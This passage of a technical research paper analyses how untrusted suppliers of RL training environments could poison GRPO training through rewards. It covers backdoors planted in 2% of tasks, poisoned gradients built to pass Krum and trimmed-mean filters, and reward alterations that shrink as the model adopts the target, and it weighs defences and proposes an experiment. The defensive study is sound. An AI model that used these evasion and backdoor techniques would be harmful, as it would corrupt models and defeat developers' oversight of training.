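$$\langle u, \Delta\rangle \le \mathrm{std}(c_1, \dots, c_G),$$

so scores can only exploit differences between attempts that the model has actually made. Take an unwanted phrase, with $c_j = 1$ for attempts that contain it and 0 for the rest. The largest possible push is 0.33 if one attempt in eight contains the phrase and 0.5 if four do. It is zero if none or all of them do. If the phrase turns up in one attempt in 1,000, a step with 256 attempts has only a 23% chance of including it even once. Rewards alone therefore can't teach a behaviour that the model never tries, although a supplier that also writes the tasks can make the behaviour more likely.

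The length of $u$ can't exceed $s$, the root-mean-square distance of the vectors $v_j$ from their average. It reaches $s$ only if the vectors all lie on one line and the scores vary linearly with position along it. If the vectors vary equally in all $G-1$ available directions, $u$ has length $s/\sqrt{G-1}$ whatever the scores are. For groups of eight, the two lengths differ by a factor of 2.65.

Averaging over prompts can widen the gap in length between poisoned and honest gradients. If 32 prompts give orthogonal gradients of equal length, their average is 0.18 times as long as each one. If a crude poison rewards the same phrase at every prompt and the 32 gradients coincide, their average is as long as each one, or 5.7 times as long as in the orthogonal case. Such a poison might show up in a log of norms, but so might an honest environment that teaches the model to use a fixed answer format.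 Both factors are small compared with the reward factor of 64 in the tests of Filtered Policy Gradient, and Krum was designed for forged gradients of any length.

### How the limit depends on the normalisation

The limit holds because GRPO divides by the standard deviation of each group. Dr. GRPO omits this division, so an attempt's advantage is just its reward minus the group's mean, the unnormalised form in *Where Groups Split* (2026). If one attempt in eight receives a reward of 1,000 and the others receive 0, its advantage is 875. If all rewards lie between 0 and 1, the largest advantage is 0.875. *Concise Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports that dropping the division shrinks advantages by nearly a factor of three at this group size. A developer who uses Dr. GRPO should therefore restrict the range of rewards before training on bought environments.

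Some runs divide by the standard deviation of the whole batch instead. According to *Many Right Answers, One Training Example*, each group's squared advantages are then proportional to its share of the reward variance. Suppose 16 environments have similar pass rates, but one gives 1,000 points for a pass while the others give one. That environment would have a million times the variance of any other and account for more than 99.99% of the batch's total squared advantage. The advantages in the other 15 would be about 250 times smaller than if all 16 gave one point. A supplier can therefore shrink other environments' advantages by scaling up its own rewards, which it can't do under group scaling.

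Group scaling has its own weakness, because it magnifies tiny differences. If seven attempts score 0.5 and the eighth scores 0.501, their advantages are the same as for seven failures and a pass. Adding a constant of 0.0001 to the denominator would shrink these advantages by only about 23%. Someone reading the scores could easily miss a difference of 0.001, so rounding scores before computing advantages would be sensible.

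A dishonest scoring program can also avoid ties. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) estimates from published training records that 44% of groups of eight have zero advantage for every response. If a program gave unequal scores within every group, about 1.8 times as many groups would contribute to its environment's gradient.

The choice of tasks probably affects the gradient's length more than the factors above. Each $v_j$ is an average over the tokens of an attempt. If the gradients of different tokens are unrelated and similar in size, the $v_j$ of a 10-token answer is ten times as long as that of a 1,000-token answer. A supplier could exploit this by asking questions with short answers, but honest environments ask such questions too, so a long gradient would be weak evidence of poisoning.

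### An equivalence theorem and its assumptions

Limiting each step doesn't guarantee that the final harm is limited. *An Equivalence Between Data Poisoning and Byzantine Gradient Attacks* (Farhadkhani, Guerraoui and colleagues, 2022) proved that, under certain conditions, an attacker who can only choose data can steer a model to the same result as one who forges gradients.

In their setting, each user $n$ has a local model $\theta_n$ fitted to their own data $\mathcal{D}_n$. A server keeps a global model $\rho$ close to all the local ones by minimising

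$$\sum_n \mathcal{L}_n(\theta_n, \mathcal{D}_n) + \sum_n \mathcal{R}(\rho, \theta_n),$$

where $\mathcal{L}_n$ measures how badly a local model fits its data and $\mathcal{R}$ penalises its distance from the global model. The theorem requires convex losses and a constant step size. It also requires that any user who supplies enough honest data can get a local model as close as they like to the one they prefer, whatever the other users do. Under these conditions, a sequence of forged gradients that settles to a limit can bring the global model to a target if and only if some dataset can bring it arbitrarily close to that target.

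The proof first replaces the forged gradients with a fixed local model, and then replaces that model with data. The first replacement works because the gradient a user sends depends only on the gap between the global model $\rho$ and the user's local model $\theta_n$. For the penalty $\lambda\|\rho-\theta_n\|^2$, the gradient is $2\lambda(\rho-\theta_n)$, so an attacker can produce a gradient of any size by choosing how far $\theta_n$ is from $\rho$. For example, if nine honest users have one-parameter models fixed at 0, an attacker who wants the global model at 1 needs a local model at 10, because the global model settles at the average. The attacker then supplies enough data to make the server learn that local model. In a test on handwritten digits, Farhadkhani and colleagues mounted an effective attack of this kind with 2,000 poisoned examples against 60,000 honest ones.

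In a language-model run, every environment gradient comes from the shared model's own attempts, so a supplier has no local model to place at 10. The losses aren't convex either. Farhadkhani and colleagues acknowledge that deep networks generally fail the learning condition, because swapping two neurons changes the parameters without changing what the network computes. They say the theory still applies to retraining a network's last layer. Even in that case, the attacker chooses both the inputs and the labels.

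One of their experiments is more reassuring for a developer who uses GRPO. When they penalised the distance between models instead of its square, no user's gradient could be longer than $\lambda$, and the forged gradients that had taken over the digit classifier no longer did so. GRPO's limit on advantages similarly restricts how hard a supplier can push the model, but not in which direction.

Farhadkhani and colleagues also point out that poisoned data are harder to detect than forged gradients, because the attacker can hand over the whole dataset and prove that every computation was correct. A supplier could likewise show the developer its tasks and code and defend an odd reward as an honest design choice.

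### Crafted images and flipped labels

The theorem leaves open how much damage poisoned data can do to an ordinary neural network. *Inverting Gradient Attacks Makes Powerful Data Poisoning* (Bouaziz, El-Mhamdi and Usunier, 2024) tested this on CIFAR-10. At every training step, the attacker computed a harmful gradient, then searched for images whose genuine gradients were close to it. The images had to be valid 32-by-32 colour pictures, so the attacker could adjust only 3,072 numbers per image, far fewer than the number of parameters in most networks.

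When 1% of the images were poisoned and training used plain gradient descent and averaging, three of four runs diverged, and the attack could reduce a network to guessing. With Adam, the same attack only slowed training. The best validation accuracy was 67.1% without an attack, 66.3% with 1% poisoned images and 62.1% with 20%, but only 10.2% with 1% forged gradients. An attacker who could only poison data therefore did far less damage than one who could forge gradients, at least against Adam.

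Bouaziz and colleagues ran MultiKrum on the gradients of single images, set to tolerate 10% bad gradients, so it kept roughly 90% of all images. When the attacker used 5% of the images to reverse the average gradient, MultiKrum kept only 0.02% of the poisoned images. When the attacker instead aimed for a gradient shifted from the honest average by a chosen number of standard deviations in each parameter, MultiKrum kept 91% of the poisoned images. It removed them no more often than random selection would have, and the network's accuracy fell sharply. Whether a poisoned gradient is an outlier therefore depends on how the attacker designs it, and an attacker who knows the filter can choose a design that passes.

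An attacker who can change only labels is closer to a supplier who can change only scores. In softmax regression, the gradient for an example with input $x$ is $(p - t)\,x^\top$, where $p$ is the vector of predicted probabilities and $t$ marks the label. A false label changes $t$ but not $x$, just as a false score changes $A_j$ but not $v_j$. In *Approaching the Harm of Gradient Attacks While Only Flipping Labels*, El-Kabid and El-Mhamdi (2025) derived a rule for choosing the label flips that most oppose the honest gradient in each round. They tested it on digits and CIFAR-10 with a regression model and a small network.

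The attacker's gradients were on average only 0.04% to 2.8% longer than honest ones, so a limit on length would have missed them. The attack also damaged networks trained with the coordinate-wise median and the trimmed mean, almost as much as forged gradients did. Randomly flipping labels with the same budget did less harm, so the choice of labels mattered as well as the number.

El-Kabid and El-Mhamdi found that, for a fixed number of flips, the attack often worked better when the attacker could choose among more examples. By analogy, a supplier that alters a few scores in each of many environments may do more harm than one that alters every score in a single environment, and would also be harder to find.

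### When changing rewards is enough

*When Can You Poison Rewards?* (Aguilar Escamilla, Hong and colleagues, 2026) studies attackers who change only the rewards in a linear Markov decision process, a simplified form of reinforcement learning. An agent moves through a series of states and chooses an action in each. The reward and the probabilities of the next state are both linear functions of a feature vector $\phi(s,a)$ that describes the state and action. The attacker has a target policy $\pi^\dagger$ and incurs a penalty equal to the total amount by which it alters the rewards.

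They call a process attackable if the attacker can make the learner follow the target policy in all but a vanishing fraction of episodes, while the average cost per episode also shrinks to zero. To test for this, they look for false reward parameters $\theta^\dagger$ that make the gap $\epsilon$ as large as possible under three conditions:

1. In every state that the target policy visits, its action must beat every other action by at least $\epsilon$ in total future reward.
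2. The reward for the target action must stay the same, so $\langle\phi(s,\pi^\dagger(s)), \theta^\dagger\rangle = \langle\phi(s,\pi^\dagger(s)), \theta\rangle$, where $\theta$ holds the true parameters.
3. The length of $\theta^\dagger$ must not exceed $\sqrt{d}$ for $d$ features.

The process is attackable exactly when the largest gap is positive. The attacker then needs to poison rewards only when the learner departs from the target policy, which a good learner does less and less often. If the largest gap is zero or negative, the amount of poisoning needed for a successful attack grows in proportion to the number of episodes, even against a standard learner with no defences.

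In a task with one state and two actions, the attack can fail if the actions share a feature. The target action has features (0.5, 0) and a true reward of 0.25, which fixes the first reward parameter at 0.5. If the other action has features (0, 1), the attacker can set the second parameter to 0, which makes the target action's reward higher by 0.25. If the other action has features (1, 0), its reward depends on the same parameter and must be 0.5, so the attacker can't make the target action look better.

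Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues then used linear processes to approximate three simulated control tasks, such as making a two-legged cheetah run. The attacker reached its goal in 97–100% of cases where the test classed the version as vulnerable, and failed in 88–93% of cases where the test classed it as robust. The test predicts well in these small tasks, but nobody can enumerate the states and features of a language model in the same way.

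The supplier of an environment writes the scoring program, so it can easily alter rewards, but the more it alters, the more false scoring there is for an audit to find. In an attackable process, the attacker alters fewer and fewer rewards as the learner adopts the target behaviour. A developer who rescores only recent attempts may therefore find no disagreement with the supplier's scores, and should keep some attempts from early in training.

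### What access the attacks require

The attacks in these papers use different kinds of access, most of which a supplier doesn't have.

| Attacker | What it changes | What it knows | When it acts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Farhadkhani and colleagues | Its own inputs and labels | The global model and the step size | Once, after planning with forged gradients |
| Bouaziz and colleagues | Images and labels | The current weights, the optimizer and the aggregation rule | Every step |
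| El-Kabid and El-Mhamdi | Labels | The current weights and gradients | Every round |
| Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues, main theorem | Rewards | The process and each action | Every action |
| Environment supplier | Scores and tasks | Its own tasks and perhaps the text of attempts | Usually before training |

The developer's weights are normally private during training, and the tasks are usually fixed on delivery. However, a scoring program receives the text of each attempt and could respond to it. If the supplier also hosts the program or a simulated website on its own servers, it can watch the model act and change the environment during the run. The developer can prevent this by running bought environments on its own machines without a network connection. The supplier could still test the poison on a publicly available model and hope that it transfers to the developer's model.

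A supplier without access to the weights would find it hard to reproduce the collapse that Bouaziz and colleagues caused, and may not want to, because a collapsed model is easy to notice.

### A backdoor at 2% of the data

Guo and colleagues planted their backdoors without such access to the target's training run. They mixed 200 poisoned tasks with 8,000 to 13,000 ordinary ones. Five models trained on maths, science or code produced harmful output in 60.5–76.3% of tests with the trigger present, compared with 10.7–25.8% for models trained only on clean data. Guo and colleagues put the average loss of safety at 73%.

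Without the trigger, the poisoned models' safety scores were within 0.6 points of the clean models' scores, and their benchmark scores fell by at most 0.4 points. The same number of poisoned tasks worked about as well in larger datasets as in smaller ones, so an attacker doesn't need to poison a fixed share of the data.

Guo and colleagues tracked rewards and the entropy (randomness) of the model's output, and neither deviated significantly in the overall figures. This shows that a backdoor can escape ordinary performance monitoring. They didn't report the norm or direction of any gradient, so their results don't show whether it would also escape a gradient monitor.

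A simple calculation suggests that it would if the monitor looked only at whole environments. Let the honest tasks in an environment have an average gradient of length 1, and let the poisoned tasks have an average gradient of the same length at right angles to it. With 2% poison, the environment gradient has a component of 0.98 in the honest direction and 0.02 in the poisoned one. It turns by

$$\arctan\frac{0.02}{0.98} \approx 1.2^\circ,$$

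and its cosine with the honest gradient is 0.9998.

| Poisoned part of the environment | Turn | Cosine with the honest gradient |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1.2° | 0.9998 |
| 10% | 6.3° | 0.994 |
| 50% | 45° | 0.71 |
| 100% | 90° | 0 |

Poisoned tasks can have a disproportionately large influence. If 44% of the honest groups contribute nothing and all the poisoned groups contribute, the turn increases from 1.2° to 2.1°. If instead the poisoned gradient is five times as long as the honest one, the turn is 5.8°.

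Sampling noise would hide any of these smaller angles. Even with a signal fraction of 0.9, two independent measurements of the same clean gradient would differ by about 26°. Reducing this angle to 1.2° would take more than 500 times as many prompts. In an update that averages 16 such environments with orthogonal gradients, the poison would rotate the total gradient by 0.3°.

The developer would have a much better chance of detecting the poisoned gradient if they knew which direction to check. At a signal fraction of 0.9, the noise has a length of 0.33, which is 0.0033 in each direction if it is spread evenly over 10,000 directions. A poisoned component of 0.02 would then stand out by six standard deviations in one step. A developer could compute such directions from examples of behaviour they fear, such as harmful answers to dangerous requests. The check would fail if the poisoned gradient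 depended mainly on a trigger that the examples lacked, or if honest tasks also pushed in the same direction.

A monitor that starts late in the training run might detect little. Guo and colleagues found that the spread of rewards on the poisoned tasks fell during training while harmful output increased. As more groups receive equal scores, the gradient from those tasks should weaken.

### The level at which a poison would show

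When an environment is wholly poisoned, its gradient can turn by 90° or reverse, but the developer needs a reference gradient to detect the change. If 16 honest environments have orthogonal gradients and one supplier reverses its scores, the cosines between that environment's gradient and the other 15 are zero before and after. To detect the reversal, the developer would have to rescore the attempts or, if the supplier made the change mid-run, compare the gradient with the environment's earlier ones.

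Comparing gradients across environments works for detecting a poisoned reward when several environments teach the same skill. If six maths environments have gradients of length 1 and cosines of 0.8 with each other, the squared distance between any two gradients is 0.4. If one supplier reverses its scores, the squared distance from its gradient to each of the others becomes 3.6, and Krum would reject it easily. A developer relying on outlier filters should therefore buy overlapping environments from different suppliers and apply the filter within each skill.

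Grouping gradients by supplier helps if the supplier has put the same poison in all its environments. With six environments whose honest gradients are orthogonal and have length 1, averaging shrinks the honest part to about 0.4 but leaves a shared 2% poison at 0.02. The poison then turns the gradient by 2.9°, compared with 1.2° for a single environment, which is still small. If only one of the six environments is poisoned, grouping by supplier dilutes the poison.

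Examining each task's gradient separately avoids diluting the poisoned gradients with honest ones. A single task's gradient is very noisy, but many poisoned tasks may share a direction. Suppose 200 of 8,200 tasks are poisoned and the noise is spread evenly over 10,000 directions. A standard result on random matrices implies that the direction of greatest variation begins to reveal the shared component once that component's length is about 7% of the noise in one task's gradient. Compressed copies of all 8,200 gradients, at 10,000 numbers each, would take up only about 330 megabytes. Honest tasks on the same subject also share directions, so someone would have to read the tasks whose gradients lie furthest along each direction to check for poisoning.

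The GRIFT experiments of Wang and colleagues already provide some support at the level of single responses. A backdoor would be a harder test than reward hacking, because the unwanted responses might be too rare for GRIFT's clustering. A developer could therefore run GRIFT on the few tasks picked out by the task-level comparison, where unwanted and ordinary responses are more likely to be balanced.

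## Whether hard but legitimate tasks would be suppressed

A rule that discards outliers may remove a hard but legitimate task and keep a poisoned reward, because the hard task can produce an unusual gradient and the poisoned reward an ordinary one. Hard tasks are at risk mainly because they contribute to few steps and often teach something that the other environments don't, rather than because of the magnitude of their gradients.

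### The gradient as a function of the pass rate

Suppose an attempt earns a reward of 1 if it is correct and 0 if it isn't. The pass rate $p$ is the total probability of all correct attempts, so its gradient is

$$\nabla p = \sum_{y\ \text{correct}} \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) = \mathbb{E}[R\,v]$$

where $R$ is the reward and $v$ is the gradient of the attempt's log-probability. The right-hand side is the expected policy gradient without normalisation. Subtracting a fixed baseline from the reward doesn't change it, because $v$ averages zero over all attempts. GRPO also divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, which is $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$ for a reward of 0 or 1, so its expected gradient is approximately

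$$\frac{\nabla p}{\sqrt{p(1-p)}}.$$

Davis and Recht (2025) derive this formula in *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?* and show that GRPO in effect maximises $2\arcsin\sqrt{p}$ instead of $p$. The formula is approximate because a real run uses the mean and standard deviation of a small group and GRPO averages over tokens.

The factor $1/\sqrt{p(1-p)}$ is 7.1 at a pass rate of 2% and only 2 at 50%, which might suggest that hard tasks dominate the update. But $\nabla p$ itself is small when the model rarely succeeds. Let $\bar v_+$ be the average of $v$ over correct attempts and $\bar v_-$ the average over incorrect ones. Since $p\,\bar v_+ + (1-p)\,\bar v_- = 0$,

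$$\nabla p = p\,\bar v_+ = p(1-p)\,(\bar v_+ - \bar v_-).$$

GRPO's expected gradient is therefore about $\sqrt{p(1-p)}\,(\bar v_+ - \bar v_-)$. *Advantage Shaping as Surrogate Reward Maximization* (2025) gives the same form. The table shows the multiplier of $\bar v_+ - \bar v_-$ at several pass rates, and its last column gives the proportion of groups in which all eight attempts get the same score.

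| Pass rate | No normalisation | GRPO, very large groups | GRPO, eight attempts | Groups with no gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.02 | 0.14 | 0.05 | 85% |
| 10% | 0.09 | 0.30 | 0.21 | 43% |
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.46 | 0.8% |
| 98% | 0.02 | 0.14 | 0.05 | 85% |

If correct and incorrect attempts differed by the same amount on every task, a task the model solves 2% of the time would on average push the model about one-ninth as hard as one it solves 50% of the time, and exactly as hard as one it has almost mastered.

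### Silent on most steps

If a task has a pass rate of 2%, all eight attempts in a group fail with probability 0.98⁸ ≈ 85%, and the group then gives no gradient. About 14% of groups contain one success, and 1% contain more. In a group with one success, the successful attempt has an advantage of 2.65 and each failure has an advantage of −0.38.

*GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* proves that a group's contribution is exactly its reward standard deviation times the difference between its average correct and average incorrect $v$. A group with one success in eight has a standard deviation of 0.33, 6.6 times the average of 0.05 for such a task. Its gradient is therefore large compared with the task's own average, but not compared with other tasks, since a group that splits evenly has a standard deviation of 0.5.

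An environment's gradient is averaged over several prompts, so it is zero less often than the gradient from a single prompt. The summaries in the earlier example supply about three prompts per step. If their pass rate were 2%, the environment would have a zero gradient on 62% of steps. With 32 prompts per step, this would happen on fewer than 1% of steps.

Rules that treat each step separately handle an environment badly if the model rarely solves its tasks. When the environment's gradient is zero, it pulls a trimmed mean towards leaving every parameter unchanged, and Krum may even select it if the other gradients are nearly orthogonal. When the model solves one of the tasks, the resulting gradient may point away from the others, in which case the rule discards it. A log might then show that the rule kept the environment on 62% of steps, even though it discarded every gradient from which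 the model could have learned.

A zero gradient also gives a monitor very little information. Ramesh, Ji and colleagues (2026) point out in *Multi-Task GRPO* that GRPO's objective can be zero both when the model always fails and when it always succeeds. The monitor therefore needs the pass rate to tell these cases apart.

Larger groups make it less likely that a hard task produces no gradient. According to *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, a prompt with a 50% pass rate needs 11 attempts to reach 95% of its large-group gradient, while a prompt with a 5% pass rate needs 69. By the same formula, a prompt with a 2% pass rate reaches 36% of its large-group gradient with eight attempts and about 82% with 64. The share of groups that produce no gradient falls from 85% to 27%. Some of Barber and Denain's interviewees accepted tasks that the model solves once in 64 or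 128 attempts, and such tasks would contribute little if the run used groups of eight.

Other algorithms could make the gradients from hard tasks outliers in length. *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calculates advantages by dividing by the group's mean reward instead of its standard deviation. If one attempt in eight succeeds, the success has an advantage of 7 and each failure has −1. The multiplier is then 0.875, compared with 0.5 for an even split of successes and failures. The paper reports better results than GRPO in all its tests, which gives developers a reason to adopt the method. If they did, a cap on gradient length would affect hard tasks more often.

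### Large gradients from easy tasks

The pass rate explains only part of a gradient's length. The best evidence comes from Wu and colleagues, who measured gradients while using GRPO to train the 3- and 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 models and the 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 model.

One mixture combined competition programming, Countdown (reaching a target number with basic arithmetic), the MATH problem set and FinQA (questions about financial tables and text). The other contained three maths tasks, from hardest to easiest: DeepScaleR, MATH and simple arithmetic. Each step used 128 prompts, with 16 attempts per prompt, and sampled the tasks with equal probability. Wu and colleagues used half-batches to correct the norms for sampling noise. To save computation, they measured only the last attention block, but checks on the first and middle blocks of one model gave the same ranking of tasks.

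The ratios of squared gradient norms given earlier, up to 15 for code against MATH and up to 33 for arithmetic against the harder maths tasks, come from the 7-billion-parameter model. A ratio of 33 means the arithmetic gradient was about 5.7 times as long. Arithmetic was by far the easiest of the three tasks, and the trained model solved over 99% of the test problems. A developer who treated long gradients as a sign of difficulty would have ranked arithmetic as the hardest.

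They also compared the norms with learning gains, defined as the average training reward after a given step minus the average before it. Code had one of the smallest gains in its mixture, and arithmetic had the smallest gain of the maths tasks in the second half of training.

Curvature may account for some of this mismatch. Wu and colleagues note that, for smooth functions that satisfy a standard condition on their shape, the squared gradient norm divided by the remaining shortfall lies between $2\mu$ and $2\beta$, where $\mu$ and $\beta$ describe the curvature. Two quadratic objectives with the same shortfall can have squared norms that differ by a factor of 33 if one curves 33 times as sharply. The norm is then a reasonable guide to how much remains to be learned within one task, but a poor one for comparing tasks.

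The experiments fit this account. Within a task, longer gradients tended to go with larger absolute advantages, but there was no such relationship between tasks. Neither reward nor the length of prompts or responses explained the differences in gradient length between tasks. This counts against the earlier suggestion that short answers make gradients longer, though six tasks are too few to rule out some effect.

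Wu and colleagues then tested whether it helps to train more on tasks with larger gradients. They sampled tasks with larger gradient norms more often, with a minimum probability of 10% for each task. The table compares average test accuracy in per cent.

| Model | Four tasks, equal sampling | Four tasks, by gradient | Maths, equal sampling | Maths, by gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, 3 billion | 52.37 | 50.46 | 63.33 | 64.20 |
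| Llama, 3 billion | 46.62 | 46.12 | 55.60 | 55.20 |
| Qwen, 7 billion | 61.97 | 60.48 | 69.67 | 66.00 |

The average fell in five of the six comparisons. In the comparison with the largest drop, accuracy on DeepScaleR, the hardest maths task, fell from 41.4% to 34.2%, while accuracy on arithmetic rose from 99.2% to 99.6%. Giving more influence to large gradients thus shifted training away from the task where the model most needed it.

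Chance alone may explain most of the differences in the table. In a further test with Llama, the sampling probabilities were almost equal, yet the four-task average was 43.69%, nearly three points below the run with exactly equal sampling. Wu and colleagues don't claim that sampling by gradient is always worse, and Chen and colleagues summarise the finding as "no consistent gain". The lack of a consistent gain is enough to show that a large gradient doesn't mean that a task is worth extra training.

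The result is encouraging for caps on gradient length but not for outlier rules. A cap would have restrained arithmetic more than it restrained DeepScaleR. A rule that penalises distance from the other gradients might have discarded arithmetic, even though it is a legitimate task.

### A hard task and a mild poison

The direction of a hard task's gradient can put the task at greater risk of suppression than the gradient's length does. Suppose five honest environments have the gradients (1, 0), (1.1, 0.1), (0.9, −0.1), (1, 0.2) and (1, −0.2). A sixth is an honest hard task with the gradient (0.2, 1.5), which mostly trains a skill that depends on the second parameter. A seventh is mildly poisoned and has the gradient (0.8, 0.3). The developer correctly assumes that one environment is poisoned, so $f = 1$.

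Krum scores each of the seven gradients by adding up the squared distances to its four nearest neighbours. For the hard task these distances are 1.80, 2.33, 2.77 and 2.89, a score of 9.79. For the poisoned environment they are 0.05, 0.13, 0.13 and 0.17, a score of 0.48. The hard task therefore looks like the attack, because the poisoned gradient is only slightly unusual for the cluster. Krum returns the gradient with the lowest score, which is (1, 0) at 0.12.

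The average of the six honest gradients is (0.87, 0.25). The last column of the table gives each update's first-order improvement on the hard task, as a percentage of the improvement from that average. Improvement is measured by the inner product of the update with the hard task's gradient.

| Method | Update | Distance from honest average | Progress on the hard task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | (0.86, 0.26) | 0.01 | 102% |
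| Average with norms capped at 1.2 | (0.85, 0.21) | 0.04 | 89% |
| Trimmed mean | (0.94, 0.10) | 0.17 | 62% |
| MultiKrum, averaging six | (0.97, 0.05) | 0.22 | 49% |
| Krum | (1, 0) | 0.28 | 36% |

MultiKrum can remove only one gradient. It removes the hard task's and averages the poisoned gradient with the other five. The trimmed mean drops the hard task's value for both parameters and keeps both poisoned values. The plain average also includes the poisoned gradient, which has little effect here.

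The numbers are invented, and a poisoned gradient of (−8, 0) would have reversed the ranking. Still, the example requires only two ordinary conditions, a poisoned gradient that partly agrees with the majority and a skill that only one environment teaches. Raising $f$ to 2 wouldn't help, because the trimmed mean would then be (0.97, 0.10), which gives no more progress on the second parameter than before.

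### What a developer would lose

Losing a hard task matters more if the model can learn from it. Pikus, Tiwari and Ye (2025), in *Hard Examples Are All You Need*, ranked school maths problems by how often a model solved them before training, then trained separate copies on different tenths of the data. Training on the hardest tenth raised three models' test accuracy by 34 to 39 percentage points, compared with 3 to 15 for the easiest tenth. The hard problems kept producing groups of attempts that included both successes and failures. This happened on 30–40% of steps, compared with 4–8% for the easy problems.

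Training on a random tenth of the problems produced gains of 29 to 36 points, nearly as much as training on the hardest tenth. Losing the hardest problems from a varied dataset might therefore reduce performance much less than the comparison with easy problems suggests. The problems also came from a single subject, so a model could learn much of what it needed from the easier ones. If an environment is the only source of a skill, the rest of the mixture cannot make up for losing it.

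Training on tasks that are too hard for a model can even make it worse. In *Limits of Difficulty Scaling* (2026), a 1.5-billion-parameter model solved 29.0% of level-four problems after training on the three easiest levels of a maths dataset, but 24.9% after training on all five. Training on a random subset the same size as the easy set gave a still lower score, so the shorter training doesn't explain the improvement. A rule that suppressed the hardest tasks would have helped such a model, even if it wasn't designed to.

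Scoring errors also matter more on hard tasks. Suppose a grading program wrongly accepts 1% of incorrect attempts. If the model truly solves half its tasks, about 1% of rewarded attempts are wrong. If it solves only 2%, about 33% are wrong, because the program also rewards 1% of the 98% of attempts that fail. A rare, large gradient from a hard environment may therefore reinforce a mistake, and someone should check the rewarded attempts before assuming that the environment is merely difficult.

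### Remedies

Averaging over steps before applying a rule helps when signals are intermittent. For an environment with three prompts per step and a 2% pass rate, the chance of seeing no gradient falls from 62% in one step to under 1% over ten. But the average can take a long time to settle. If the difference between correct and incorrect attempts is constant, the standard deviation of a single group's multiplier is 2.4 times its mean at a 2% pass rate, compared with 0.13 times at 50%. The hard task would need about 350 times as many groups for its average to be equally steady.

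Averaging also can't bring a different skill's gradient close to the others, so a hard task whose true gradient is (0.2, 1.5) would stay far from the cluster.

Comparing an environment with its own past avoids this problem, because a hard task whose gradient has always pointed towards the second parameter won't look unusual. Wu and colleagues' results support this approach, since norms tracked other training statistics within tasks but not between them. Each environment needs a separate history. Lv and colleagues criticise a method that averages past rewards across all tasks, because it may fail to distinguish a hard task from one whose scoring rule gives lower numbers.

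The main weakness of this remedy is that models sometimes learn hard tasks suddenly. *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025) describes models with 4 and 14 billion parameters whose success rose abruptly after long periods with little signal, on tasks including program synthesis and bouncing-ball simulations. *On the Emergence of Implicit Curriculum in RLVR Learning Dynamics* (2026) proves, under simplifying assumptions, that such a jump follows a long plateau when the gap between difficulty levels is too large. During the plateau, rewards come mainly from lucky guesses, so the gradients carry little useful information.

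A fixed threshold based on the plateau would flag the environment just as it became useful. The developer could adjust the expected gradient norm for the pass rate, using the factor $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$, so that a rise from 2% to 50% wouldn't be suspicious on its own. But the pass rate also jumps when a model discovers a loophole or a supplier changes the scoring program. The developer should therefore rescore some attempts after a sudden change, while keeping the environment in training.

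Comparing gradients within groups of similar tasks can protect hard tasks as well as expose reversed scores. If four other environments taught the skill in the example, with gradients near (0.2, 1.5), the hard task's gradient would be close to theirs and Krum would not reject it as an outlier. Krum needs at least five environments per group for $f = 1$, so a developer with 16 environments could form only three groups.

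Subject alone is also a poor basis for grouping. Wu and colleagues found a larger spread of gradient norms among their three maths tasks than among their four tasks from different fields. Grouping by subject and pass rate would make the comparison fairer, but the groups would be smaller, and pass rates change during training. Grouping by the gradients themselves would be worse, because the mild poison in the example would join the large cluster and the hard task would be left outside it.

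Lv and colleagues use one standard deviation for each type of task instead of one for each prompt. This keeps some of the differences in difficulty between prompts and makes tasks with different scoring rules comparable. Combined with extra weight for hard successes, it raised the average score of a 4-billion-parameter model from 62.2 to 63.0. Like scaling by the whole batch, this method is safe with untrusted suppliers only if the developer first restricts the range of rewards.

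Checking a gradient's length and direction separately prevents length alone from counting as evidence of poisoning. Davis and Recht show that, for a single prompt, GRPO's normalisation multiplies the expected gradient $\nabla p$ by a number that depends on the pass rate and group size, which changes the gradient's length but not its direction. A cap can therefore limit length, while a separate check on direction tests what the environment teaches.

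That check should compare the environment's direction with its own earlier direction, with tasks that teach the same skill, or with the gradient that independent scores would give on the same attempts. Of these, only the independent scores could reveal a mild poison that was present from the beginning and has no close counterpart elsewhere. Comparing directions with the majority would make the hard task in the example look more suspicious than the poison, because the hard task lies 82° from the centre of the cluster and the poison only 21°. Scaling every gradient to length 1 lowers the hard task's Krum score only from 9.79 to 5.70, while the poison's score is 0.44.

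A developer can also give hard tasks more influence on training. The method of Ramesh and colleagues raises the weight of tasks that lag behind and fills each batch so that each task's share of the prompts with non-zero gradients matches its weight. It improved accuracy on the worst task by 16 to 28 percentage points over standard GRPO. However, a poisoned reward that the model rarely earns would also look like a lagging task, so the method would train on it more. Restricting the extra weight to audited environments would be safer.

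### An experiment to measure the trade-off

A useful experiment would measure how much poison each aggregation rule removes and how much hard-task learning it suppresses, in the same training mixture. Liu and colleagues show how to report both sides of a trade-off. When they scaled down updates that they judged risky and changed how they sampled tasks, forgetting of earlier tasks fell from 6.53 to 1.32 points, while performance on newly trained tasks fell only from 61.21 to 60.05.

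1. Build 16 environments, several of which teach overlapping skills. Twelve should have pass rates between 20% and 80%, and two should have hard tasks with pass rates near 2% and scoring programs that people have checked. The other two are the ones to poison.
2. Make an easier version of each hard environment by including part of the solution in the prompt. This raises the pass rate without changing the subject, so the experiment can separate the effect of difficulty from the effect of an unusual skill.
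3. Prepare an honest version of the two remaining environments and three poisoned ones. One poisoned version reverses the scores, one hides a backdoor in 2% of the tasks, and one flips scores at random. The abstract of *Noise-corrected GRPO* describes a way to model random flips and reports that comparing attempts within a group already reduces their effect, so they serve as a weak form of corruption.
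4. Train the same starting model with the plain average, a trimmed mean, MultiKrum, a norm cap, and a cap combined with inspection. Keep the number of attempts and steps equal. Allow perhaps 1,000 steps, because 100 or 300 might end before a hard task's plateau does.
5. Add a control that discards as many gradients as MultiKrum does, but chooses them at random.
6. Measure the planted behaviour and the hard skills on separate test tasks, and repeat every run with several random seeds.

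For the poisoned runs, let $b$ be how often the model shows the planted behaviour. The proportion of poison that a rule removes is

$$\frac{b_{\text{average}} - b_{\text{rule}}}{b_{\text{average}} - b_{\text{clean}}}$$

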